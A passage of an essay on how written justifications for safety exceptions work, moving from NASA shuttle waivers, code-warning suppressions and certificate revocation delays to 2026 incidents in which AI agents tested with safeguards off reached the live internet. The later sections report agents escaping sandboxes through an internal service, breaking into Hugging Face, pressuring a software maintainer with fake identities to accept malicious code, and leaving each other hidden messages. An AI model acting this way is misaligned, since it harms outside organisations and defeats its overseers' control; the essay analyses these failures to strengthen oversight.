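The last reason was especially weak because the leak check could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas through. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after NASA first raised the pressure of the check there, and to 88% after the second increase.

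### One manager and six waivers

The July 1985 damage was in the nozzle joint, whose seals were similar to those between the booster's segments. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint held until someone had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. That test is much easier to meet than Marshall's rule, and each damaged flight makes it easier by widening the range of damage within NASA's experience.

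Mulloy waived the constraint for six launches in a row. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or of these waivers in the briefing documents for any launch review. Mulloy's superiors in the shuttle programme apparently did not know the constraint existed.

In December 1985, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell asked for the O-ring problems to be closed, so that NASA would stop reviewing them before every flight. Russell gave 17 reasons, although Thiokol was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why he had made the request, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem as closed anyway on 23 January 1986. Challenger launched five days later, and the launch constraint did not come up at its launch review.

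The joint that failed on Challenger, between two segments of a solid rocket booster, was at 31°F at launch, far below the previous low of 53°F. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. A log that contains only overrides likewise omits the cases needed for comparison.

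### Normalisation of deviance or pressure to launch

The best-known explanation is the normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When engineers and managers noticed something that the design did not allow, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. That judgment became the baseline for the next anomaly. In her account, people could reach a disastrous decision while following the rules and believing what they wrote.

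The written record helped this happen, because each acceptance became a precedent. The February 1985 entry in the table, for example, cites the previous year's review as support and relies on redundancy, which NASA had officially ruled out in 1982. The entry was also a one-page summary of an 18-page analysis, and it left out the warning about cold weather. Giving a reason commits people to treating similar cases alike, which the first section described as a safeguard. Here that commitment made the mistake harder to undo, because grounding the shuttle over familiar damage would have meant admitting that earlier flights should not have gone ahead.

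The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because NASA lowered its standards a little each time it got away with a flight. NASA also tended to track only anomalies outside its past experience, so it could stop tracking damage it had accepted once.

A competing account puts more weight on schedule pressure and on managers who overruled engineers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, Thiokol engineers testified that they had warned the night before the launch that cold could freeze the O-rings. Company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. Some engineers had never accepted the joint. A 1978 Marshall memo called a proper seal "mandatory" to prevent a catastrophic failure. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in writing that the joint could lead to deaths.

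I think each account explains a different period. Until early 1985, most of the people who signed seem to have sincerely thought the joint was safe, and Boisjoly himself wrote in his memo that the accepted position had been to fly "without fear of failure". Pressure better explains the 17 reasons in December and the decision on the night before the launch.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is normalisation, the waiver needs a reviewer who did not approve the earlier ones, and if it is pressure, the reviewer should not be responsible for the schedule. A reviewer who met only one of these conditions could still have approved the O-rings.

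### Thousands of reasonable exceptions

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited dangerous debris of this kind. But foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. After a large piece came off in 2002, they justified the next flight by restating earlier assessments. During Columbia's last mission, the head of the mission management team looked up that justification and called it "lousy".

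The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 items rated Criticality 1 or 1R, of which 3,233 had waivers. More than 36% of these waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board also found stock phrases in many hazard reports. One of them, "based on experience from previous flights this hazard is an 'Accepted Risk'", could be written about any hazard that had not yet killed anyone.

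A form that someone fills in once cannot catch an exception that outlives its reasons. It records whether an override makes sense on the day someone signs it, and the approval stays valid when the facts change. The 1982 rationale cited five shuttle flights without a leak, and it still cited them after hot gas had damaged O-rings on flight after flight. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with an outdated judgement about internet access.

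The other problem is that many small risks can add up to a large one. If *n* waivers each have an independent chance *p* of destroying the shuttle on a given flight, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of the 3,233 waivers carried a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 risk of destroying the shuttle on a given flight, a reviewer could reasonably approve each one, but together they would destroy the shuttle on about one flight in 31. NASA could not add up the actual risks because many rationales gave no probability, and the Board found that no office was responsible for assessing the shuttle's total risk.

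Adding up the risk of each exception, even correctly, would miss exceptions that are dangerous only in combination. The National Research Council found that NASA's analyses concentrated on single failures. At an AI company, two teams could each write an honest, specific justification, one for switching off a misuse filter because the model is in a sandbox, and the other for giving the same sandbox internet access because the filter is on.

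But a large number of waivers does not prove danger. NASA's count of the most critical items rose from 2,369 to an estimated 4,686 after Challenger, largely because engineers began to list individual components. Before Challenger, Criticality 1 parts on the orbiter, the shuttle's winged crew vehicle, had failed 56 times in flight without any of the feared consequences. A member of the Columbia Board told TIME that many of the shuttle's waivers were legitimate.

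### What happened to the remedies

In 1988, the National Research Council recommended independent review of every rationale for the most critical parts, formal criteria for approving waivers, and a ranking of critical parts by how likely they were to cause a disaster. It also called for a list of launch rules that nobody could waive, since NASA was waiving an average of two rules at each launch.

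NASA had already decided that any change affecting a rationale would require the rationale to be approved again. This was the right rule for the O-ring problem, but the auditors found that staff were unsure about it or had not heard of it, and that many saw updating a rationale as routine bookkeeping. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel expected new sign-offs by safety staff to help ensure that every waiver got proper attention, but by 2003 more than a third of waivers had gone ten years without a review.

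The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed moving the power to grant waivers from the shuttle programme to an independent engineering authority. The authority alone would grant waivers, and it would have its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

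One of the Board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which grants few waivers and does not let managers adjust requirements without outside approval. The Navy's separate reactor programme, which also keeps such decisions away from managers responsible for budgets and deadlines, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Both programmes also train their staff more thoroughly than NASA did, so their record does not show how much the rule on waivers contributed to safety.

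The best-documented result is that a two-year review cut the number of waivers for all requirements, critical or not, from nearly 6,000 to about 500 (Kelly, 2005, *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*). Thousands had covered parts that no longer flew, systems that NASA had since redesigned, or procedures it no longer needed. The cut made the remaining waivers easier to manage, but removing a waiver for a part that no longer flies does not make the shuttle safer. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from an earlier clean-up after Challenger, so NASA did not carry out another thorough review until it had lost a second crew.

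The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, all without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

NASA had a strong reason not to let waivers expire, because an expired waiver might have grounded the shuttle for years while engineers redesigned a part. An AI company can usually switch a filter back on in seconds, so it can make every override lapse after a few weeks. Anyone who wants to renew an override should have to give current evidence rather than cite the last approval, and the reviewer should see every other override in force on the same system.

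## Exceptions to security rules in software and web certificates

NASA's waivers stayed in force until someone withdrew them, whereas a company's security exceptions usually have an end date. Suppose a hospital bans outdated software from its network, but its radiology department owns a scanner whose software the maker no longer updates. To keep the scanner connected, the department files a request that gives a business reason and proposes a compensating control, a protection that makes up for the missing one, such as a separate network for the scanner. The form also names a risk owner, the manager who answers for any harm. Someone then approves the exception until a set date.

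Some of these elements appear in the security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. The Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)* reproduces one of these controls, which covers traffic between an organisation's network and outside telecommunications services. The organisation must document each exception, the mission or business need behind it, and how long that need will last. It must also review the exceptions at intervals it chooses and remove any that are no longer supported by an explicit need.

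The end date and the review can limit an exception even when the written reason is poor. An exception justified only by "business need" still ends in June if the form gives a June end date and someone enforces it. An auditor can also check the date, the owner and the separate network much more easily than a vague reason.

### Comments that silence warnings

Programmers use static analysers to look for likely mistakes in code without running it. A programmer who disagrees with a warning can suppress it, often by typing a short comment beside the code. The comment creates a standing exception, and the programmer usually doesn't have to give a reason for it.

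Some tools can require a written reason for an exception. The programming language Rust lets programmers attach a reason when they silence a warning, and an optional check flags cases where they don't. ESLint, an analyser for JavaScript, has an add-on rule called require-description that does the same. Both checks can detect whether the field contains text, but not whether the text makes sense.

In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) read the code surrounding about 700 suppressions in Java projects to find out why programmers silence warnings. They looked separately at comments in the code and at settings files that silence warnings more broadly. Only 4% to 5% of the suppressions hid a plain false alarm. In 61% to 68%, the warning was technically correct but the code didn't need to change, for example because it was only a test. The other 27% to 34% hid real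 problems that programmers had put off fixing. Some of these delays were probably careless, though a programmer with a deadline can sensibly postpone a small repair.

The reason for suppressing a warning is often hard to recover later. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 113 suppressions from Python projects, choosing changes whose descriptions mentioned the checking tool. They read the code and any related discussion, and reproduced the warnings when that was not enough. They still could not establish a reason for 36 of the 113.

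The same study includes a rare case in which reasons were compulsory. Students on a software engineering course had to justify every warning they decided not to fix. Across 46 projects they left 274 warnings, and the researchers accepted the justification for 240. The other 34, or 12%, were students' mistakes. That is a much smaller share of bad exceptions than in the Java study, but the students worked on small, new projects, and the two research teams used different standards. The study also had no comparison group of students who could ignore warnings without giving a reason.

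Even a good reason for suppressing a warning can go out of date. In ten Python projects, Hu and colleagues found that 50.8% of suppressions no longer silenced anything. A programmer might suppress a warning about a badly chosen name, then change the name but leave the suppression comment in place. Such leftovers are mostly clutter, but they can also hide later warnings that nobody has considered. The researchers found 59 suppressions that may have done this, hiding at least 184 warnings.

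Having the software check whether an exception is still needed is more reliable than asking for better reasons, which would not get outdated exceptions removed here any more than they would have with the shuttle's waivers. Rust, for example, lets programmers suppress a warning in a way that produces a new warning once the original would no longer appear.

### Reasons that cover less than the exception

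Outdated exceptions matter more in attack detection. Security teams run detection rules that search computer logs for signs of an intruder, and when a rule raises too many false alarms, they add an exclusion to make it ignore certain events. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of these rules, and estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exceptions therefore accumulate here much as they did at NASA.

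In one example, the written reason is better than most. A rule raised an alert whenever certain scheduled tasks on a Windows computer were deleted or disabled, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender removes and re-adds its tasks during upgrades, which caused false alarms. The maintainer added an exclusion with a comment explaining this, but gave no condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

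The exclusion is also much broader than the comment suggests. It applies to every event in which the computer's own account acts, and to all the tasks in the rule, including those for system backups and disk encryption. A reviewer who read only the comment would think they were approving an exception just for Defender upgrades. The same mismatch could occur with an override form for an AI safeguard if a tester explains why one experiment needs the filter off, then switches it off for the whole project. The reviewer therefore needs to see the change to the settings alongside the reason for it.

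Dhananjeyan and U also asked whether an attacker could deliberately fit an exclusion. Among the exclusion values that identified files by name or location, any program could match 64.1% by choosing a suitable filename, without special access. The maintainers' reasons generally do not address this, because they are about the harmless program that caused the false alarm. An AI company that exempts requests labelled "internal test" from its classifier should likewise ask who else could add that label.

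Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack. Dhananjeyan and U suggest the reason is that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops those alerts. Switching off a misuse filter has the same effect if misuse would show up only in the filter's own log. An end date is useful because it prompts a review even when nothing seems wrong.

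### Sending the file anyway

Many companies use data-loss prevention software, which can stop an employee from emailing a spreadsheet of customers' card numbers. Some of these systems let the employee send the file after typing a business reason. In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied a similar tool at a software company with more than a thousand engineers. The tool blocked code that seemed to contain passwords or keys, called secrets. Developers could bypass it by adding a fixed string of characters, and they did not have to give a reason.

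Between June 2019 and May 2020, developers bypassed 51.4% of about 142,000 warnings that an upload might contain a secret. They removed the suspected secret in 26.2% of cases and abandoned the upload in 22.4%. These figures measure how often people override a warning when doing so takes almost no effort, but not how much having to write a reason would change that.

The researchers then surveyed developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 replied. Half said the tool had flagged something that was not a secret or was already in the code. But 16 (14%) said they had uploaded a real secret and would not remove it. Some of these thought the risk was low because the secret only protected test systems. Another 8% had uploaded a real secret but intended to remove it later, and 14% had already removed theirs.

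The survey was anonymous because developers in the pilot studies had worried about being blamed. Few of those 16 people would have given the same answer on a signed form. The accountability that comes with written justifications may discourage careless overrides, but it also discourages honest explanations. A company that wants to know why people override a safeguard should ask them separately and anonymously.

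A menu can make the problem worse. GitHub's menu, described in the first section, has no truthful option for someone who has uploaded a real, working secret and plans to leave it there. Adding one would produce an embarrassing but accurate statistic.

Removing the secret, the safe choice, was also harder than overriding the warning. Developers who removed a secret made 6.6 upload attempts on average before the warning stopped, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass. A few extreme cases probably inflate these averages, but removing a secret from a project's history does take effort. Typing a sentence would add perhaps half a minute to the bypass, which is unlikely to deter someone facing an hour of repairs. Making secrets easier to remove might reduce careless overrides more than requiring a written reason would.

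The company checked developers' judgement with a second system, which scanned the code again later and continued to report secrets that developers had let through. If a secret was real, the team had to replace it, whatever reason the developer gave for uploading it. An AI company could similarly scan the outputs of every test that ran without a filter, regardless of what the tester wrote on the form.

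### The five-day rule for faulty certificates

Web certificates are the best example of what happens when outsiders read the reasons given for security exceptions. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website and encrypt the connection. Specialised companies issue certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust.

An issuer that learns it has issued a certificate in breach of the industry's rules must revoke the certificate (cancel it early). The rule, quoted in Wilson's *Revocation Timelines* (2024), allows five days, though the limit is 24 hours for some faults. Revoking on time is the safety default, which a delay overrides. Some delays are reasonable, because a bank or hospital could lose its website over a trivial error if it has not installed a replacement in time.

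The rule does not allow delays, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tolerated some in exceptional circumstances if the issuer explained them publicly. In its guidance, Mozilla told issuers to publish their reasons immediately, preferably before the deadline. They had to explain in detail why the situation was exceptional and, if customers had asked for the delay, give a separate reason for each customer.

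The guidance also banned the boilerplate statement that the issuer did not consider the certificate a security risk. The statement may well be true of a particular formatting error, but it would be equally true of most others. Deadlines are also useful even when an error is harmless, because customers who need a month to replace certificates after a typing error will probably need a month after a serious security failure too.

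### How Entrust explained its delays

Entrust, a long-established issuer, had used the banned argument itself. In 2020 it discovered that it had signed 606 certificates, belonging to 142 customers, with the wrong hash algorithm. Entrust reported that it had at first seen "no immediate security issue", but agreed to revoke the certificates after talking to Mozilla. It then promised not to decide against revocation again, to plan for the deadlines and to recommend automatic replacement to its customers.

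Entrust's later explanations were more specific. When 322 certificates contained the wrong location details, it listed eight customers who objected to immediate revocation, along with their reasons. Some had a year-end freeze on system changes. Mozilla wanted this kind of detail, and it was probably true, but the end of the year is not an exceptional event. Entrust could more usefully have explained why it sold certificates with a five-day revocation rule to customers who could not replace them for weeks.

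In March 2024, Entrust found that some certificates lacked a required link to its policies. It kept issuing them for a time, which Mozilla described as a deliberate decision, and then missed the deadline for revoking them. It explained that the process was "in most cases manual and complex" for customers. Two months later it was late again with a different batch and blamed its own "insufficient processes and resources".

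The second explanation is more damaging to the company but much more useful to a reader, who can then ask how many people the company will hire. Mike Shaver, a participant in Mozilla's public discussion, similarly pointed out that Entrust's improvement plan contained no step to increase resources for investigating such errors.

An issuer can also repeat the wording of the test it has to pass. Entrust had misplaced a sentence in its own policy document, which meant that 6,008 certificates broke the policy. It decided not to revoke them and cited "exceptional circumstances", much as Kentucky judges cited "flight risk". According to another participant in the discussion, Entrust changed its position only after a representative of Google's browser team said the certificates were still faulty.

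### What the readers checked

Shaver and others compared each explanation with other evidence, starting with Entrust's own promises, rather than judging only whether it sounded reasonable. Several steps in the plan Entrust published in June 2024, including better testing and encouraging customers to automate, closely resembled its commitments from 2020. If Entrust had kept the earlier commitments, it needed to explain why they had failed, and if it hadn't, readers had little reason to believe the new ones.

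Shaver looked at three delays that Entrust had included in its report to Mozilla. For two of them, Entrust had given no customer-by-customer information, apart from a comment that named four of more than 100 affected customers. Checking whether required information is present needs no expert judgement, and an AI company could do it by counting how many override forms contain the facts it requires.

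Entrust had said for years that it was encouraging customers to automate, but participants noted that it charged extra for an automation tool. The extra charge weakens the company's excuse that its customers replace certificates by hand. It does not prove that Entrust was insincere, since a company can promote a product it sells.

The most heated argument was about an email Entrust had sent to customers. Entrust said it had not offered them a delay, and published a sample of the email with the instructions blacked out. Someone who had seen the original revealed that the hidden part told customers to select "Revoke within 30 days". Entrust denied trying to conceal anything and said this was a standard option in its software, which at the time offered only 30 days or immediate revocation. Entrust later added a three-day option. Shaver thought the instruction was fairly harmless but found the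 redaction very concerning.

Few internal override forms would get this much scrutiny. The readers were volunteers with technical knowledge and access to old reports, and some had worked at other certificate issuers. That experience helped them judge what was feasible, although people with ties to competitors may also have been less forgiving.

### Two browsers withdraw their trust

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates by default. The change eventually applied to certificates issued after 11 November. Google cited six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Todd Wilkinson replied on behalf of Entrust that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to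 the decision.

Mozilla followed on 31 July, deciding to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates issued after 30 November. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, explained that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken. Mozilla had earlier called the original errors relatively minor and said Entrust's poor response had made them substantially worse.

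The written explanations contributed to the browsers' decisions to drop Entrust, mainly as a record that readers could compare over several years. No single bad explanation led to its removal. The issuing errors and missed deadlines would have counted against Entrust even without any explanations, but it would have been harder to tell an unlucky issuer from one that was not improving.

The requirement was much less successful at preventing delays. According to Shaver, Mozilla's guidance had been substantially the same since 2019, yet Entrust kept missing deadlines. In a May 2024 presentation, Wilson described numerous recent delays as a problem for the industry, so the concern extended beyond Entrust. There may have been even more delays without the guidance, but there is no comparison group of issuers that could delay without explaining why.

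### Late revocations after Entrust

A month after Google's announcement, DigiCert, a larger issuer, faced a similar choice. It had left out an underscore in some of its checks that customers controlled their web addresses, and had 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates (DigiCert, 2024). After discussing the likely disruption with browser makers and the wider community, it decided to take up to 120 hours. This still overrode the rule, but DigiCert consulted the people who would judge its decision and set a time limit. Entrust's example may have encouraged this caution, though one case cannot show that it did.

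Issuers continued to give vague reasons. In October 2025, the Chinese issuer SHECA (2025) announced that it had missed a deadline "due to some reasons" and would need eight more days. This was only a preliminary notice, which an issuer can follow with a fuller account. But Mozilla's guidance at the time of the Entrust dispute asked issuers to give their reasons in that first notice, when readers could still object before the delay ended.

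The more promising rule changes address the cause of the delays. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that writes the certificate rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Customers will find it hard to keep replacing certificates by hand every few weeks, so the most common excuse for delay should become rarer. Mozilla also began to require issuers to prepare and test plans for revoking many certificates at once.

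In a 2022 report on Bugzilla, the public site where Mozilla collects these explanations, another issuer, like Entrust, blamed customers who replaced certificates manually. As with the doctors' comments on alerts, a recurring explanation can show what to fix, even when it is a poor excuse.

### Who reads the reason, and what happens next

| Exception | Who reads the reason | What follows from a bad one |
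|---|---|---|
| Silenced code warning | Perhaps a colleague who reviews the code | Usually nothing |
| Blocked work file or secret | Perhaps the security team, if the system asks for a reason at all | Depends on the company; a second scan can catch the mistake anyway |
| Late certificate revocation | Browser makers and anyone else who is interested | Public questions and, after repeated failures, loss of the browsers' trust |

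The certificate system had by far the strongest readers, but four years still passed between Entrust's promises and the browser makers' decisions. One reason may be the size of the penalty. Removing an issuer disrupts every website that uses it, so a browser maker will hesitate to remove one over a single weak explanation, and the issuer knows this.

An AI company has more freedom because it can impose small penalties quickly. For example, if a team's explanations fail a check, the company could require prior approval for that team's overrides for the next three months. This works only if the person checking the explanations is as independent of the project's manager as Google and Mozilla were of Entrust.

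The form could also compare each new request with the team's previous one, the kind of comparison that hurt Entrust most. When a tester asks to switch off the same filter again, the reviewer should see what the team wrote last time, including any promise to make the override unnecessary. If the team promised in March to build a test that works with the filter on, and asks for another exception in June, the reviewer should first ask what happened to that test.

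## Turning off a model's safeguards for tests and vetted customers

AI testers often run models without safeguards as a matter of routine, whereas certificate issuers have to explain each missed deadline in public. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models they were testing had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. All three were measuring how well models can hack, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. They had good reasons to do so, but each test also had a second weakness, either an open internet connection or missing monitoring. It is much less clear that anyone had recently considered whether that weakness was justified.

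### Why anyone switches safeguards off

A classifier that blocks hacking requests would make a hacking test hard to interpret, because a low score could mean that the model is incapable or that the classifier works. A company needs to know what the model itself can do before deciding how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI (2026) gives this reason for testing without safeguards in its technical report on the July incident, and AISI gives much the same one.

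Security specialists want the classifiers off so that they can do their jobs. According to Anthropic's customer help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone can use the company's ordinary models to review code or patch known faults, but the classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware or checking whether an attacker could exploit a weakness.

Switching off a model's safeguards can mean several things. A tester can remove a classifier without changing the model. Refusal training changes the model itself, so a tester who wants no refusals needs a different version, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the models involved had no classifiers or misuse monitoring but had kept their safety training. They could still refuse, and one stopped after concluding that its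 target was real.

Testers may also leave out the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's request), live monitoring, or a second model that reviews risky actions. These safeguards can matter a great deal. After its own incident, OpenAI repeated a hacking test with the software and system prompt of ChatGPT, its public product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in this setup. OpenAI's technical report describes similar experiments with its coding product as preliminary.

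A hacking test requires turning off the classifier, but rarely the monitoring, because watching a model doesn't change its score. The system prompt is a harder case, since instructions to be careful might also make the model try less hard. An override form should require a separate reason for each protection, because a single box for "safeguards" would let a good reason for removing the classifier justify removing the others.

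### The open internet connection at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. A human maintainer caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

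The agents did not have to break out of anything. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had deliberately disabled the developers' classifiers.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. Still, the difference suggests that a permission that is reasonable for one model can be reckless for another.

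AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". A written justification requirement probably would not have made it revisit the judgment sooner. Internet access and disabled classifiers were both standard in its cyber tests, so the team was following the default and had no departure to explain.

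If AISI had required a reason for giving the agents full internet access, the team could have offered two: a human attacker would have the internet, and the agents needed to download tools. Both reasons are specific and true, and a reviewer who asked only whether the access was useful would have approved it. A more demanding reviewer might have noticed that downloading tools requires access to only a few approved sites. AISI says it already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, so the obvious question was why it didn't use them in this one.

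The form would also have needed a question about what would stop an agent from using the connection against someone. There was little to stop one. AISI's general security monitoring could pick up odd traffic afterwards, but nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

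AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published before the July incident, describes an earlier warning. In a cyber test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI responded by securing its systems further. But the episode was also evidence about internet access, and if permission for that access had lapsed after any such alert, someone would have had to consider that evidence.

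Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. Given that the classifiers were also off, Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising". This is easier to say in hindsight, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour so severe. Even so, Willison saw the danger of combining these two conditions just from reading about them, and a company appoints a reviewer from outside the team to spot such dangers.

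AISI now says that internet access "must be actively justified rather than a default". This requires teams to give a reason and also changes the default, so they must now act to open the connection rather than to cut it. In Kentucky, the default probably influenced judges more than the duty to give a reason did, and the same may be true here.

The *Incident Report* does not specify whether the justification must be in writing, who reads it or how long it remains valid. These details matter because the justification "a real attacker would have internet access" applies to every cyber test. If reviewers accept it each time, it will become boilerplate, and AISI will have added paperwork without improving on its earlier practice.

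### A connection that nobody knew about

In Anthropic's incidents, nobody had chosen to give the models internet access. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and the prompts given to Claude models described a simulation with no internet. The machines were actually online, and several models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

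Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. It searched 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

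A rule requiring written reasons could have applied to the disabled classifiers, since switching them off was a deliberate choice. The tester would presumably have written that the model would be in a sealed environment. Anthropic says that testing without safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model. The tester's reason would have been specific and sincere but false, and a reviewer would have had no cause to object. Writing it down might even have made people more confident, because a signed statement makes an assumption look checked.

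The form could have helped if it had asked for evidence, such as who tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, when they tried and what happened. That test would take minutes. Two companies filling in the field together might also have discovered that neither had done the test.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By the later assessment, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Reviewers of override forms face the same difficulty when they infer what people believe from what they write.

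### Monitoring that never reached the test

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet while they attempted ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking tasks. Their sandbox was connected to an internal service that supplied software, and the agents exploited flaws in that service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, mainly to find solutions to their tasks. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

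OpenAI had deliberately turned off its classifiers. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work but, by its own account, had not extended them to these evaluations. Requiring a written justification for switching off a monitor cannot catch this omission, because the monitors were never on for these evaluations.

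If monitoring had been the default for every agent with tools, leaving it out would have been an override, and one that was hard to defend because the test did not require monitoring to be off. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It has revised its monitoring since July, so the version available at the time might have done less well.

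The incident did include some clear decisions, and a written reason could have been most useful for those. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the software service to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

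Someone decided to let the run continue in June and to restart the evaluations in July. If the person restarting them had been required to list every earlier alert and explain why it no longer mattered, they would have had to address the messages between agents, which one team had noticed in late May and responders had seen again in June. The leaders handling the July response did not understand the messages' significance. Similarly, NASA's launch constraint on the booster joint never came up at Challenger's launch review.

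I doubt that this would have been enough by itself. "We have blocked the weakness the agents used" was a true and good reason to restart, but the agents found new weaknesses. A fuller account of what they had been doing since May might still have led someone to add monitoring or delay the restart.

### When the rule would have applied

| Test | The other weakness | How it arose | Would it have triggered a written reason? |
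|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open internet | Standard practice in its cyber tests | No, because it was the default |
| Anthropic | Open internet | A mistake that neither company knew about | No, because nobody chose it |
| OpenAI | No monitoring of the models' reasoning | Existing monitors did not cover these tests | No, although continuing in June and restarting in July could have |

A written justification requirement applies when someone is about to loosen a safeguard. It has no effect if safeguards are already loose by default, or if they are loose without anyone knowing. An organisation therefore has to choose a protective default and check that its systems actually use it before the requirement can help.

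Before each test, software could try to reach the internet from the sandbox, confirm that the monitor is running, and refuse to start if any safeguard is looser than the default without an approved exception. The system's actual state would then trigger the justification form, even if the tester was mistaken about it. Approving the set-up of a test would also be better than approving each run, since nobody could read 141,006 justifications.

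Impossible tasks played a part in all three cases. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task's limits. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Several of the Claude models looked for real targets after failing to reach their simulated ones.

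An override form should ask whether anyone has solved the task by the intended route. Flawed tasks explain only part of the misbehavior, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the right instructions. A tester may have a good reason to keep unsolved tasks, since they help find the limits of a strong model. Keeping them would be a reason to tighten the sandbox and monitoring for those tasks in particular.

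### New rules for approval, monitoring and restarts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Cyber tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify the set-up before every evaluation. Every prompt should state the limits of the exercise as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as facts, which can turn out to be wrong. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

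For tests that still need the internet, Anthropic says it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its declared scope. This is a better question than why the tester needs access, because AISI's team could easily have explained why its agents needed the internet in July, but could not have shown that it would catch them within minutes.

Anthropic is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A justification form cannot prevent these accidents, because an employee who doesn't know that a protection is missing will not fill out the form.

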